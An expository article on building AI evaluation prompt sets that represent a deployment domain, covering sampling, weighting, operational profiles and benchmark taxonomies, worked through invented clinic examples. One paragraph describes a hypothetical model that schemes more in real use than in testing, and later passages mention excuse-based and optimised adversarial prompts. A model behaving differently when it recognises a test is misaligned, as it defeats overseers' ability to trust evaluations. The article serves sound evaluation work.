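# Building evaluation prompt sets that represent a deployment domain

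## What it means for a prompt set to represent a domain

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems largely by sending them a set of prompts (questions, instructions, sometimes whole conversations) and grading the replies. A reusable prompt set, together with its scoring rule, is called a benchmark, and its result is usually reported as one percentage. Most readers of that percentage want to know how often the system will fail its users, who will send many requests beyond the few hundred or few thousand in the set. How well the percentage predicts that failure rate depends a good deal on how the prompts were chosen.

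A system's *deployment domain* is the set of all requests, with their context, that it will receive in a stated use over a stated period (survey statisticians would call this the target population). The *domain error rate* is the share of those requests that the system gets wrong, counting each request as often as it occurs. Most of the requests do not exist before release, so an evaluator has to estimate the rate from a sample, as a pollster does with voters.

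In an invented example, a network of clinics runs an assistant that answers patients' messages. The messages come in four types, and the assistant handles the common types well and the rare ones badly.

| Type of message | Share of messages | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Medication | 25% | 4% | 100 |
| Symptoms | 12% | 8% | 96 |
| Possible emergencies | 3% | 20% | 60 |

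The last column adds up to 316, so the domain error rate is 3.16%. A real clinic network would not know the shares or the error rates exactly. The example specifies them so that readers can see how far an estimate is from the true value.

### From domain to score

An evaluator at the clinic network draws prompts from a *sampling frame*, the list or source available to her, such as last quarter's message log, because she cannot draw them from the domain itself. From the frame she takes a sample of, say, 500 messages. The assistant answers them, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the share of wrong answers is the score. The frame may miss part of the domain, her selection method may favour some messages over others, the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and the grader may make mistakes.

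Matthew Salganik goes through most of these links for opinion polls in section *3.3.1 Representation* of *Bit by Bit*, using the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 as an example. The magazine posted ballots to 10 million Americans and got 2.4 million back. They pointed to a victory for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Coverage was poor because the names came mainly from telephone directories and car registrations, which during the Depression over-represented richer people, who leaned towards Landon. Only 24% of recipients replied, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so, which biased the selection further. The magazine wrote to everyone on its list, so chance played no part in choosing whom to ask. An ordinary margin of error covers only chance, so it would have been tiny and would not have revealed either problem.

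Prompt sets can miss whole regions of a domain. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked chatbots with about 3,000 items from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. Simple fact lookup made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 percentage points more than among the real questions. Users asked a lot about climate policy and the energy transition, but the benchmark had almost nothing on either. The comparison covers only the two halves of one benchmark, so it doesn't describe climate testing in general. A language model did the labelling, but labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points. The cause is plainly the sampling frame, because even careful sampling from science textbooks won't produce questions about carbon taxes.

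Even when a frame covers the whole domain, biased selection can make the sample unrepresentative. If the clinic's evaluator skims the log and picks messages that look interesting, or drops the ones her graders find ambiguous, the 500 that remain will differ from the log in ways she cannot measure. The remedy is a *probability sample*, in which every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. In a *convenience sample*, which is chosen because it is easy to get, those chances are unknown. Random samples still vary by chance. At a true error rate of 3.16%, 500 random messages will produce about 16 errors on average, and 10 or 22 would not be unusual. A larger sample reduces this variation but does not correct poor coverage or biased selection, as the poll with 2.4 million ballots showed.

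Survey researchers treat the last link, grading, as part of measurement rather than representation. Perfect sampling with bad survey questions still produces bad estimates (Salganik, *Bit by Bit*, section 3.3, *The total survey error framework*). Grading of AI systems is often unreliable. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Microsoft tool for auditing AI systems, had three language models judge the same 120 conversations for deception. They rated 80%, 82% and 95% of the conversations acceptable. The two judges with the closest totals still disagreed about 26 conversations.

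Automated tests can also misgrade answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected working code because it lacked details the prompt had never asked for, while others passed incomplete code, so the errors lowered some scores and raised others.

Adding prompts does not correct the errors of an unreliable grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the survey framework to AI evaluation and estimated the sources of uncertainty in a safety score, using 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. The choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Conventional error bars omit the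 variance from the choice of judge, which does not shrink as the number of items grows. The study used only 36 prompts and three judges, so the exact split may not carry over to other tests. Still, the result agrees with *AILuminate* (2025), in which the benchmark's developers named evaluator error as the largest source of error they had observed.

### Two error rates for one system

Suppose the clinic's evaluator instead used equal numbers of each message type. With perfect grading and enough prompts to make chance negligible, she would report an error rate of 8.25%, the plain average of 1%, 4%, 8% and 20%. The assistant's error rate in the domain would still be 3.16%.

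Both numbers are correct. The 3.16% is the probability that the assistant mishandles the next message to arrive. The 8.25% is the error rate it would have if emergencies came in as often as requests to move an appointment. Emergencies are rarer than that, but the equal set gives the evaluator more of them to study. Among 400 prompts in natural proportions, only 12 would be possible emergencies, and she could expect two or three errors among them, too few to learn much from. The equal set gives her 100 emergencies and about 20 errors. If she knows the true shares, she can also recover the 3.16% from the equal set by multiplying each type's error rate by a *weight*, here its share of the messages, and adding up the results. The unweighted 8.25% is misleading if someone takes it for a forecast.

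The choice can even reverse a comparison. A rival assistant with error rates of 3%, 4%, 6% and 8% on the same four types would have a domain error rate of 3.76%, which is worse than the first assistant's, but its error rate on the equal set would be 5.25%, which is much better. The clinics' choice between the two should depend on how serious an error in an emergency is compared with an error about parking, and neither percentage accounts for that.

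The two sets can each be called "representative" because the word has several senses. Chasalow and Levy, in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), trace it to the idea of one thing standing for another, which can happen in several ways. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller classified the usages around 1980, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied their list to AI in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022). Two of the senses matter most for prompt sets. A *miniature* reproduces the proportions of the population, while *coverage* requires only that every relevant kind be present, in any numbers. The clinic's natural-proportions set is a miniature, and its equal set provides coverage. If an evaluator calls a prompt set representative without saying in which sense, readers have to guess between results as different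 as 3.16% and 8.25%.

### Three claims that one percentage can support

Someone who reports a 3% error rate may be making a claim about the prompts tested, about the larger population those prompts are meant to represent, or only about what the system can get wrong. Each claim needs different evidence.

The narrowest reading of a score covers only the prompts tested, such as "the assistant got 16 of these 500 messages wrong." This claim requires sound grading but no sampling theory. It is useful, for instance, when the clinic's engineers want to know whether Tuesday's update made the assistant worse on the same 500 messages.

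Most readers take the percentage as a rate over the population that the prompts represent. In its report AI 800-3, summarised in *New Report*, the US standards institute NIST separates benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) from *generalized accuracy* (expected accuracy over the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy therefore depends on which questions count as similar. The clinic's equal set has a generalized accuracy of 91.75% over a population in which the four types are equally common, but no clinic has such patients. Fogliato and colleagues crossed six kinds of deception with four conversational situations in their audit and wrote five scenarios for each combination. They write that their rate holds for the conversations that this design generates. More conversations would only make the rate more precise for that same artificial population, and a claim about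 deployment traffic needs a separate argument that connects that population to the traffic.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a related limit. Under suitable conditions, a benchmark score estimates a model's expected error on the problem from which the benchmark's items are drawn, but those conditions alone do not justify generalising from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to image classification as a whole. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and 25% of real ones, so it passes a 10% safety limit in testing but exceeds it in use. A representative sample of prompts would not, by itself, reveal this difference.

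Showing that a failure exists places the fewest requirements on the prompt set. If the assistant once tells a patient with crushing chest pain to book a visit for next week, then it can make that error, whether the message was drawn at random or written by a nurse trying to cause trouble. Stress tests, which use prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failure, rely on this. The message has to be one that a patient might send, and the grader has to be right, but no sampling frame or weights are needed. Finding a failure this way doesn't show how common it is. Nor does finding no failures prove that none exist. Edsger Dijkstra made this point about software in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972): testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent. A set of 500 messages with no errors is evidence that errors are uncommon in the population those messages represent,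 but there may still be some.

### How benchmark builders choose their items

Most published benchmarks do not select their items in a way that would support the population claim. The best evidence is a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer then answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from and how the builders picked them.

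In the review, 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience samples, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Stratified sampling divides the domain into non-overlapping groups, or *strata*, and samples within each. Builders added synthetic examples to 47.5% of the benchmarks. More commonly, they mapped a space of tasks and deliberately chose items within it, or filtered a larger collection by a rule. Both approaches can give good coverage, but neither gives each item a known chance of being selected.

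These figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience samples and "another 27.0%" used them in part, which would bring the total to 39.3%. They also describe the 17.1% simply as random sampling. As a check, pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 papers. Their answers to the sampling question overlapped by only 37.8%, the second-lowest figure among 30 questions, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.122 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random sampling is probably a minority practice, but its exact share is uncertain.

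Even the 17.1% figure overstates how well the field represents deployment domains. A benchmark counted as random if its builders defined a space of tasks and drew from it at random. One of the review's examples drew informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to test how well models rewrite them in academic prose. Random selection helps the sample represent the frame, but it doesn't show that the frame resembles the passages people bring when they want help with their academic prose.

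Bean and colleagues advise builders to use random or stratified sampling so that items represent the whole task space, and to check the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or machine-generated sets. They argue that a small, well-designed set can support better conclusions than a large one, at lower cost. They give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so scores on a benchmark that borrows them will not predict how well a model handles large numbers. They also recommend including reworded versions of the same question, because models are sensitive to phrasing. These variants serve a different purpose, which is to test a known weakness, and they make the set a less accurate miniature of the domain unless users send such variants as often as they appear in the set.

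The review acknowledges several limitations. It excludes benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review and those published in specialised venues. This is a serious gap for deployment questions because OpenAI, for example, reports results on internal benchmarks with each model release. The automated screening may also have discarded relevant papers, and most papers had only one main reviewer.

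The review also stops at 2024, and the field has grown a great deal since. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers with new or updated evaluation resources from January 2022 to August 2026, and more than a third of them date from the last eight months of that period. About half of those recent papers contain model-generated material, much as in 2024, but the share that use a language model as grader has risen from 25.8% to 40.3% in two years. Differences between judges, which Fogliato and colleagues found could span 15 points, therefore matter to many more benchmarks now. Wang did not record how benchmark builders sampled their items, so it is unclear whether they have followed the advice on sampling.

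## Defining the domain and the unit to be sampled

Random selection reproduces the proportions of the population the evaluator draws from, so she has to define that population before she collects any prompts. "Messages that patients send to the assistant" doesn't specify whether to include messages that parents write for their children, which languages to include, or what period to cover. The period matters because patients ask more about coughs in winter. The clinic's evaluator might choose messages in English or Spanish that adult patients send through the network's app from January to March 2027. If she then drops the Spanish messages because her graders can't read them, her error rate applies only to English messages, and she should say so.

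*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) asks builders of benchmarks for coding agents (AI systems that edit and run code) to name a user population, a product, a rule for which sessions count and a time window. The product matters because people take different requests to different chatbots. Among the five platforms compared in *ShareChat* (2025), Claude had the highest share of technical help, at 17.0%, while information seeking made up 63.3% of requests on Perplexity, a search-oriented service. Users also differ between products. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares users of Bing Copilot with those in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and warns that test sets built from WildChat may not generalise to the average chatbot user.

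The evaluator also needs the list of permitted uses, mainly to decide which answers are right. The clinic's assistant may explain a bill but must not prescribe medication. If a patient asks it for antibiotics, the request still belongs in the domain because a patient sent it. The correct reply is to refer the patient to a doctor.

It is harder to decide whether deliberate misuse belongs in the domain. Suppose one message in 200 comes from someone trying to trick the assistant into approving a controlled drug, and half of these attempts succeed. Including them raises the domain error rate from 3.16% to about 3.39%, but that figure doesn't show how easy the assistant is to trick. It is also unstable, because once one person finds wording that works, others can copy it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, treats reliability under stated conditions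 as separate from safety and security, which need their own analyses of hazards and threats. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, likewise allow for separate models of normal, hazardous and malicious use of the same software. The clinic's evaluator would do best to report separate rates for ordinary use and attempted misuse, and to say which messages she counted in each.

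### Messages, conversations and patients

An evaluator can sample messages, conversations, sessions (single sittings with the product), tasks or users. Each choice gives a different population, because some people write far more than others and some conversations run much longer.

Suppose 1,100 patients send the clinic network 10,000 messages in a quarter. A hundred of them have long-term illnesses and send 40 messages each, while the other thousand send six each. Of the frequent senders' 4,000 messages, 1,600 are about administration, 1,500 are about medication, 700 are about symptoms and 200 are possible emergencies. At the error rates given earlier, the assistant gets 172 of these messages wrong, or 4.3%. It gets 144 of the other patients' 6,000 messages wrong, or 2.4%. The total is 316 errors per 10,000 messages, the same as before.

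If the evaluator draws messages at random, 40% of her sample will come from those hundred people, and her estimate will centre on 3.16%. If she draws patients at random and takes one random message from each, only 9% of her sample will come from those hundred people, and her estimate will centre on 2.57%.

Suppose also that the messages form 4,000 conversations, half with one message and half with four. The assistant gets 1% of the messages in one-message conversations wrong and 3.7% of those in four-message conversations. If errors occur independently of one another, four questions about the same 316 errors have four different answers.

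| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of messages does the assistant get wrong? | 3.16% |
| What is the error rate for the average patient? | 2.57% |
| What share of conversations contain at least one error? | 7.5% |
| What share of patients meet at least one error in the quarter? | About 20% |

Real errors tend to cluster within patients and conversations, which would lower the last two figures and also affects the margin of error.

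Messages are concentrated among a few senders in practice, as in the example. In *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders*, a study of older adults, 8.1% of 16,023 senders wrote 39.7% of the messages, averaging 61.2 a year compared with 8.2 for everyone else. Frequent senders can also differ medically. Among 7,653 people with type 2 diabetes in *Use of and Medical Decision-Making in Portal Messages Among Patients*, 72.4% of the heaviest users had an insulin prescription, compared with 50.5% of the lightest. A sample of messages therefore contains a larger share of complicated cases than a sample of patients would.

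The right unit depends on the decision. Staff who correct the assistant's mistakes one by one can plan their workload from the error rate per message, which is the domain error rate defined earlier. Someone worried about harm might prefer whole tasks, such as getting a repeat prescription, because every reply can be accurate and the patient can still end up without the medicine. Tasks take more work to define, though. In Zhao's example of a billing dispute that runs over several turns, the evaluator must decide where the task starts and ends, whether handing over to a human counts as success, and how to classify disputes that the customer abandons.

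The evaluator can sample one unit and report on another if she keeps the necessary counts. For example, if she samples patients and takes one message from each, she can estimate the per-message rate by weighting each result by the number of messages that patient sent.

### What has to travel with the prompt

A patient's message often makes sense only alongside other material that the assistant had when it replied.

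| Material | Example at the clinic network | What a test without it loses |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | An instruction never to change a dose | The rules the assistant works under |
| Earlier turns | The patient has named two drugs | The meaning of "Can I take it with the other one?" |
| Files | A photograph of a rash | The evidence for the answer |
| Tools and their data | The patient's medication record on that day | Errors in looking things up |
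| Retrieved documents | The leaflet that a search returned | Errors caused by an outdated leaflet |

Zhao adds the text-generation settings, the filters, and the routing that determines which model answers. If any of these changes, an old result may no longer apply, even if patients keep asking the same things.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two clinical products that use the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before recommending anything. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two products.

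They also ran an experiment with 180 transcripts, three models and four sets of instructions. Coders scored the replies from 0 to 2 on how well they helped a user check them. Instructions that explicitly asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 throughout. The effect of the system prompt therefore depends on the model, so an evaluator can't test without it and apply a standard correction afterwards.

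Keeping only the first message of each conversation avoids much of the trouble of storing context, but it discards a lot of the domain. In the clinic example, it would discard 6,000 of the 10,000 messages, including every follow-up question and correction. In the 4,782 sessions that Slinko and colleagues collected, only about a third of the roughly 14,000 user messages were first messages. First messages averaged 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19, which would make sense if people stop repeating what they have already explained. To test a new model on a later message, an evaluator can store a *prefix*, a real conversation up to and including that message, and have the model write the next reply.

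A test can also provide more context than users do. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, point out that some coding benchmarks give the agent the names and input formats of the functions it must write. Scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how the agent will handle requests from developers who leave out these details.

### The operational profile

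Software engineers worked on much the same problem decades before chatbots. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories based his approach on the *operational profile*, a list of a program's operations with the probability that users will call each one. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to construct one.

Williams and Musa (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, divide the work into five steps. Engineers identify who or what starts operations (customers, administrators, other machines), list the operations, have experts review the list, and estimate how often each operation occurs from logs, business data or, if neither is available, informed guesses. They then divide each rate by the total to get the probability of each operation.

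Williams and Musa give the example of a call-forwarding service with a budget of 500 test cases. Answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 21% of use and get 105 cases, while fax calls make up 17% and get 85. Recovery from a hardware failure has a probability of one in a million, so its proportional share is zero. Williams and Musa still assign it two cases because a failure during recovery would be so serious.

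The clinic's table of message types is a small operational profile, and Musa's method uses the same kind of weighted sum as the one behind the 3.16% to relate testing to use. According to *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989), if engineers choose test cases strictly at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate later seen in the field. Engineers who skip repetitive cases to find faults faster will see a higher failure rate than users do, and must correct the measured rate. In one of the paper's examples, the correction halves it.

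The profile matters because the number of faults is a poor guide to how often users will meet them. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

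A wrong profile can make the estimate wrong even when every test result is right. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten users asked the easier kind of question, the expected score would be 87.3%, and if only one in ten did, it would be 58.8%. The paper applies operational profiles to language models, but it simulates the profiles from benchmark datasets and leaves measuring real ones to later work. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the probabilities from a usage log and accounts for the uncertainty of a short log in the result. It also requires the inputs within each group to be similarly difficult. The clinic's "symptoms" category would probably fail that condition because it ranges from a blocked nose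 to unexplained weight loss.

A list of operations describes use less precisely when the inputs are written in ordinary language than it did for telephone exchanges. Zhao cites experiments in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An evaluator who writes one tidy prompt per operation may therefore misjudge the error rate even if the operations are in the right proportions. Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argued in *An extended operational profile model* that even for conventional software, operations alone do not adequately represent use in most industrial applications.

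A plain list also leaves out the order of events. Poore and Trammell instead model use as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to the next, and generate test cases by following random paths through those states. Each path is a complete scenario of use, with its steps in a plausible order.

### Task flows in coding sessions

Slinko and colleagues applied a similar idea to coding agents in October 2026. They work for JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and studied 4,782 sessions from software engineers using its products for everyday work. Each session is one conversation between a developer and an agent. They describe a collection of sessions by its *task flow*, meaning how long the sessions are, which types of task the messages contain, and how users move from one type to the next. A language model sorted the messages into 16 types. On a sample of 100 sessions,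 three models agreed on an average of 76.1% of labels, but there are no human labels to check their accuracy against.

Just over half the sessions (50.9%) contained a single user message. Slinko and colleagues study interactive work, so they based their task-flow analysis on the 33% with at least three. They compared those sessions with SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from recorded software issues. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of that benchmark, but well under half of the developers' messages. The developers also asked for explanations, plans, reviews and test runs, and switched between types of request within a session. For example, a developer might request a feature, ask how the existing code behaves, and then ask for a review.

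Three public collections of coding sessions also differed from the JetBrains sessions. SpecStory was the most similar but had more planning, DataClaw consisted largely of short commands to run things, and SWE-chat was mostly execution and planning. The collections differ in users, product and collection method, so the comparison can't establish which of these causes the differences. Still, a builder who borrows another product's task flow may end up with a prompt set that doesn't represent their own deployment domain.

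To measure how closely a benchmark matches its target, Slinko and colleagues compare the two on session lengths, task types and transitions. For each, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, and subtract it from 1. The alignment score is 100 times the geometric mean of the three results:

Alignment = 100 × (length match × type match × transition match)^(1/3)

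The original SWE-Bench Pro prompts score zero because each is a single message and the target excludes single-message sessions, even though these make up half of all JetBrains sessions. The score depends on that choice of scope, and a different session rule would have changed it.

Splitting each task into three successive messages brought the score to 59.6. Adding questions about the code, with their number and positions chosen to maximise alignment, raised it to 77.8. Planning and code review are missing because nobody has a reliable automatic way to grade them. Optimising for alignment also pushes the share of rare requests towards zero, so Slinko and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for the dangerous ones, such as destructive commands. They did not test whether a better-aligned benchmark predicts success in real use more accurately.

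Their pilot compared whole and split versions of 700 tasks on four models. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. The share of tasks solved rose or fell depending on the model, mostly within the variation between repeated runs. They ran each condition only three times and did no significance tests, so they could have missed a modest effect on success. The cost result still shows that a single-message test can badly underestimate what an agent will cost in interactive use.

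Two sets of tasks with the same mix of types can still differ within each type. Shayanfar and colleagues measured 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks by how widely the required change spread through the code, how much it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, including pairs that both consisted mostly of bug fixes or mostly of new features. Part of this difference comes from how the benchmarks were built. One includes only changes to existing functions, while another includes only tasks that require the agent to restore at least 100 deleted lines. Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to compare a benchmark's tasks with changes they have already completed.

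### Real prompts in an unrealistic test

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues published an audit showing how much can change even when the prompts come from the same users. They checked whether ten benchmarks, plus a test of AI graders as a control, measure eight aspects of interaction, including clarifying questions, memory across turns, and help for users who want to check an answer. Two trained coders scored each aspect 0, 1 or 2 using the benchmarks' papers and documentation, and agreed on 92% of the scores.

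Chatbot Arena, where visitors talk to two anonymous models and vote for the better one, scored 1 on four of the eight aspects. Arena-Hard uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, but it scored 1 on only one aspect and 0 on the rest. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations and keeps some of the earlier turns, but it grades one reply against a checklist and scored 1 on only two aspects. Rifts also starts from real conversations and grades only the next reply, but it received the top score for clarification and for building shared understanding because it grades those directly.

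Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that how a benchmark is constructed, rather than where its data comes from, determines what it measures. They base this broad claim on only one matched pair and two further cases, and a different set of eight aspects would have produced different scores. But Arena-Hard alone shows that an evaluation can use realistic inputs and still be unrealistic, because the builder still decides how much of the exchange to reproduce and what counts as a good reply.

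The clinic's evaluator could make the same mistake even with a perfect random sample. Suppose a patient writes that her chest "feels funny", and the assistant replies with an accurate list of common causes. A grader who checks only for medical accuracy will mark the reply correct, even though the assistant should have asked whether she was short of breath.

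## Building from a taxonomy, and filling it with written or synthetic prompts

Once the clinic's evaluator has defined her domain, she needs prompts from it. Before the assistant launches, there is no log to draw them from, so she might start with a *taxonomy*, a scheme that sorts possible requests into categories, and then write or generate prompts for each category. Any kind of request that fits none of the categories will be missing from the test.

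### From dimensions to quotas

To build a taxonomy, an evaluator first chooses the dimensions along which requests differ, preferring those likely to affect the error rate. Common choices are topic, task, type of user, language, difficulty and risk. She then splits each dimension into categories that do not overlap, so that two people would sort the same message the same way. For example, a message about a rash that appeared after a new pill could fit under both "medication" and "symptoms". A written rule can settle this, such as counting any message that names a medicine as medication unless it might be an emergency.

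A *cell* is a combination of one category from each dimension. The number of cells is the product of the number of categories in each dimension, so it grows quickly.

| Dimension | Categories | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | Administration, medication, symptoms, possible emergencies | 4 |
| What the patient wants | Information, advice, an action, a document, a complaint resolved | 20 |
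| Long-term illnesses | None, one, several | 60 |
| Language | English, Spanish | 120 |
| Difficulty | Easy, medium, hard | 360 |
| Harm from a wrong answer | Minor, moderate, severe | 1,080 |

With a budget of 500 prompts, she has fewer than one for every two cells. Even with ten per cell, or 10,800 in all, she would learn little about any single cell. If the assistant got 20% of a cell's messages wrong, it would still make no errors on ten random messages from that cell about one time in nine. Adding a seventh dimension with four age groups would raise the number of cells to 4,320.

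Dropping impossible combinations doesn't help much. If every possible emergency counts as severe, the 180 cells that pair emergencies with minor or moderate harm disappear, and 900 remain. She should also keep cells that are merely odd, since a patient may ask to move an appointment and mention chest pain in the last line.

The evaluator has to get most of the reduction by crossing fewer dimensions. She might fully cross only message type, language and difficulty, which gives 24 cells, and assign each a *quota* of 20 prompts, for a total of 480. For the other dimensions, she would set only overall minimums, such as 100 prompts from patients with several long-term illnesses. She could then report an error rate for those patients as a group, but not for the Spanish speakers among them who ask hard questions about medication. Software testers sometimes require only that every pair of categories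 from different dimensions appears together at least once. With the six dimensions above, that takes at least 20 prompts. A set built this way can expose failures that two features cause together, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

Quotas need not be equal. An evaluator may want more prompts in the cells where errors do the most damage or where she expects the assistant to struggle. Once the cells are full, someone who hasn't seen the intended labels should sort the prompts again, because writers can drift from the categories they were assigned. If a fifth of the "hard" prompts are easy, the error rate for hard prompts will look too low.

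### Three sources of categories

Benchmarks take their categories from different kinds of sources. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, uses economic statistics. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification of medical work that clinicians checked. *AILuminate*, the safety benchmark of the industry association MLCommons, uses a list of hazards.

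| | GDPval | MedHELM | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 44 occupations in 9 sectors | 22 subcategories in 5 categories | 12 hazards, each with 2 types of user |
| Contents | 30 tasks per occupation | 1 to 7 datasets per subcategory | 1,000 prompts per hazard |
| Who supplied them | Experienced professionals | Earlier researchers and a hospital system | Three commissioned suppliers |
| What counts equally in the overall score | Each task | Each dataset | Each response |

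Patwardhan and colleagues used cut-offs to choose 44 occupations from the whole US economy. They kept the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. To estimate that share, they had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or not. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into test tasks, and at least three people reviewed each test task.

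Patwardhan and colleagues used O\*NET's ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency to decide whether an occupation was digital enough to include, but not to decide how many test tasks each kind of work should get. The professionals matched their tasks to O\*NET's list so that the tasks would cover a range of work. The public subset of 220 tasks covers 71% of O\*NET's skills and 63% of its general work activities, but only 14% of its specific tasks (208 of 1,470), so a claim of broad coverage means little without the level of detail at which it was measured.

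To score a model, experts compared its work with a professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the October 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Each occupation contributes five of the 220 tasks, so all 44 occupations count equally, regardless of how many people work in them or what they earn. The result supports a comparison between models and professionals on self-contained computer work in those occupations. It doesn't show that a model could do 47.6% of the work, partly because the benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or personal information. The prompts are also more detailed than a manager's instructions might be, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average.

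MedHELM started with tasks from an earlier literature review, which the researchers and one clinician organized into a list of 98. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties sorted the list's subcategories into its five main categories, and their answers matched the intended arrangement 96.7% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that the categories are distinct, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. The clinicians also rated the list's comprehensiveness at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments, after which it grew to 121 tasks.

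The clinic's evaluator could borrow the ten tasks that MedHELM lists under patient–provider messaging, which include handling refill requests and identifying urgent messages. She would still have to add to them, because the taxonomy classifies the work of clinicians and other staff and has no obvious place for a patient's question about parking.

The journal version, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, fills the 22 subcategories with 37 datasets, each a small benchmark. Fifteen subcategories have only one dataset, so the datasets cover every subcategory but far from all 121 tasks. The overall score weights every dataset equally, regardless of size. Clinical decision support has 12 datasets and administration has five, so decision support counts more than twice as much because more datasets were available or easier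 to build.

The choice of weights affects which model scores higher. In MedHELM, o3-mini beats DeepSeek R1 on the overall average (0.77 to 0.75), but DeepSeek R1 does better on patient communication (0.89 to 0.84). A clinic network that only wants to answer patients' messages would do better to use the patient communication scores. MedHELM is designed to allow such comparisons on a specific type of work, although most of its subcategories rely on a single dataset.

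AILuminate has the simplest structure. It combines 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice, with two types of user. The naive user asks for something hazardous outright, while the knowledgeable user offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons told its suppliers to spread their prompts evenly, which gives about 500 for each combination in the official test set. The score is the share of responses that break the benchmark's rules, so each hazard has a weight of one twelfth.

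Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules on 10% of the self-harm prompts and 1% of the prompts for each of the other 11 hazards. Its score is 1.75%. If self-harm makes up 60% of the hazardous requests it actually receives, and the prompts in each category are otherwise typical, it will break the rules on 6.4% of those requests. MLCommons turns most scores into grades by comparing them with a reference system. The results are evidence of how well a system resists these prompts, but they can't be used to forecast how often users will receive harmful answers.

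The grading rules limit the claim further. For health advice, graders check whether the response includes a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct, so a reply with the wrong dose of a medicine would pass if it included advice to consult a doctor. The clinic network could learn very little about medication errors from a good grade.

### What quotas leave out

Filling every cell of a taxonomy shows only that the test covers what its designers thought of. AILuminate's developers acknowledge that they left out expert attackers who adapt their prompts to a particular system. In an exploratory study for the project, the company PRISM Eval found that optimising prompts against a model could raise their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The benchmark's prompts cover only two other types of user, so they could not have been used to estimate that increase.

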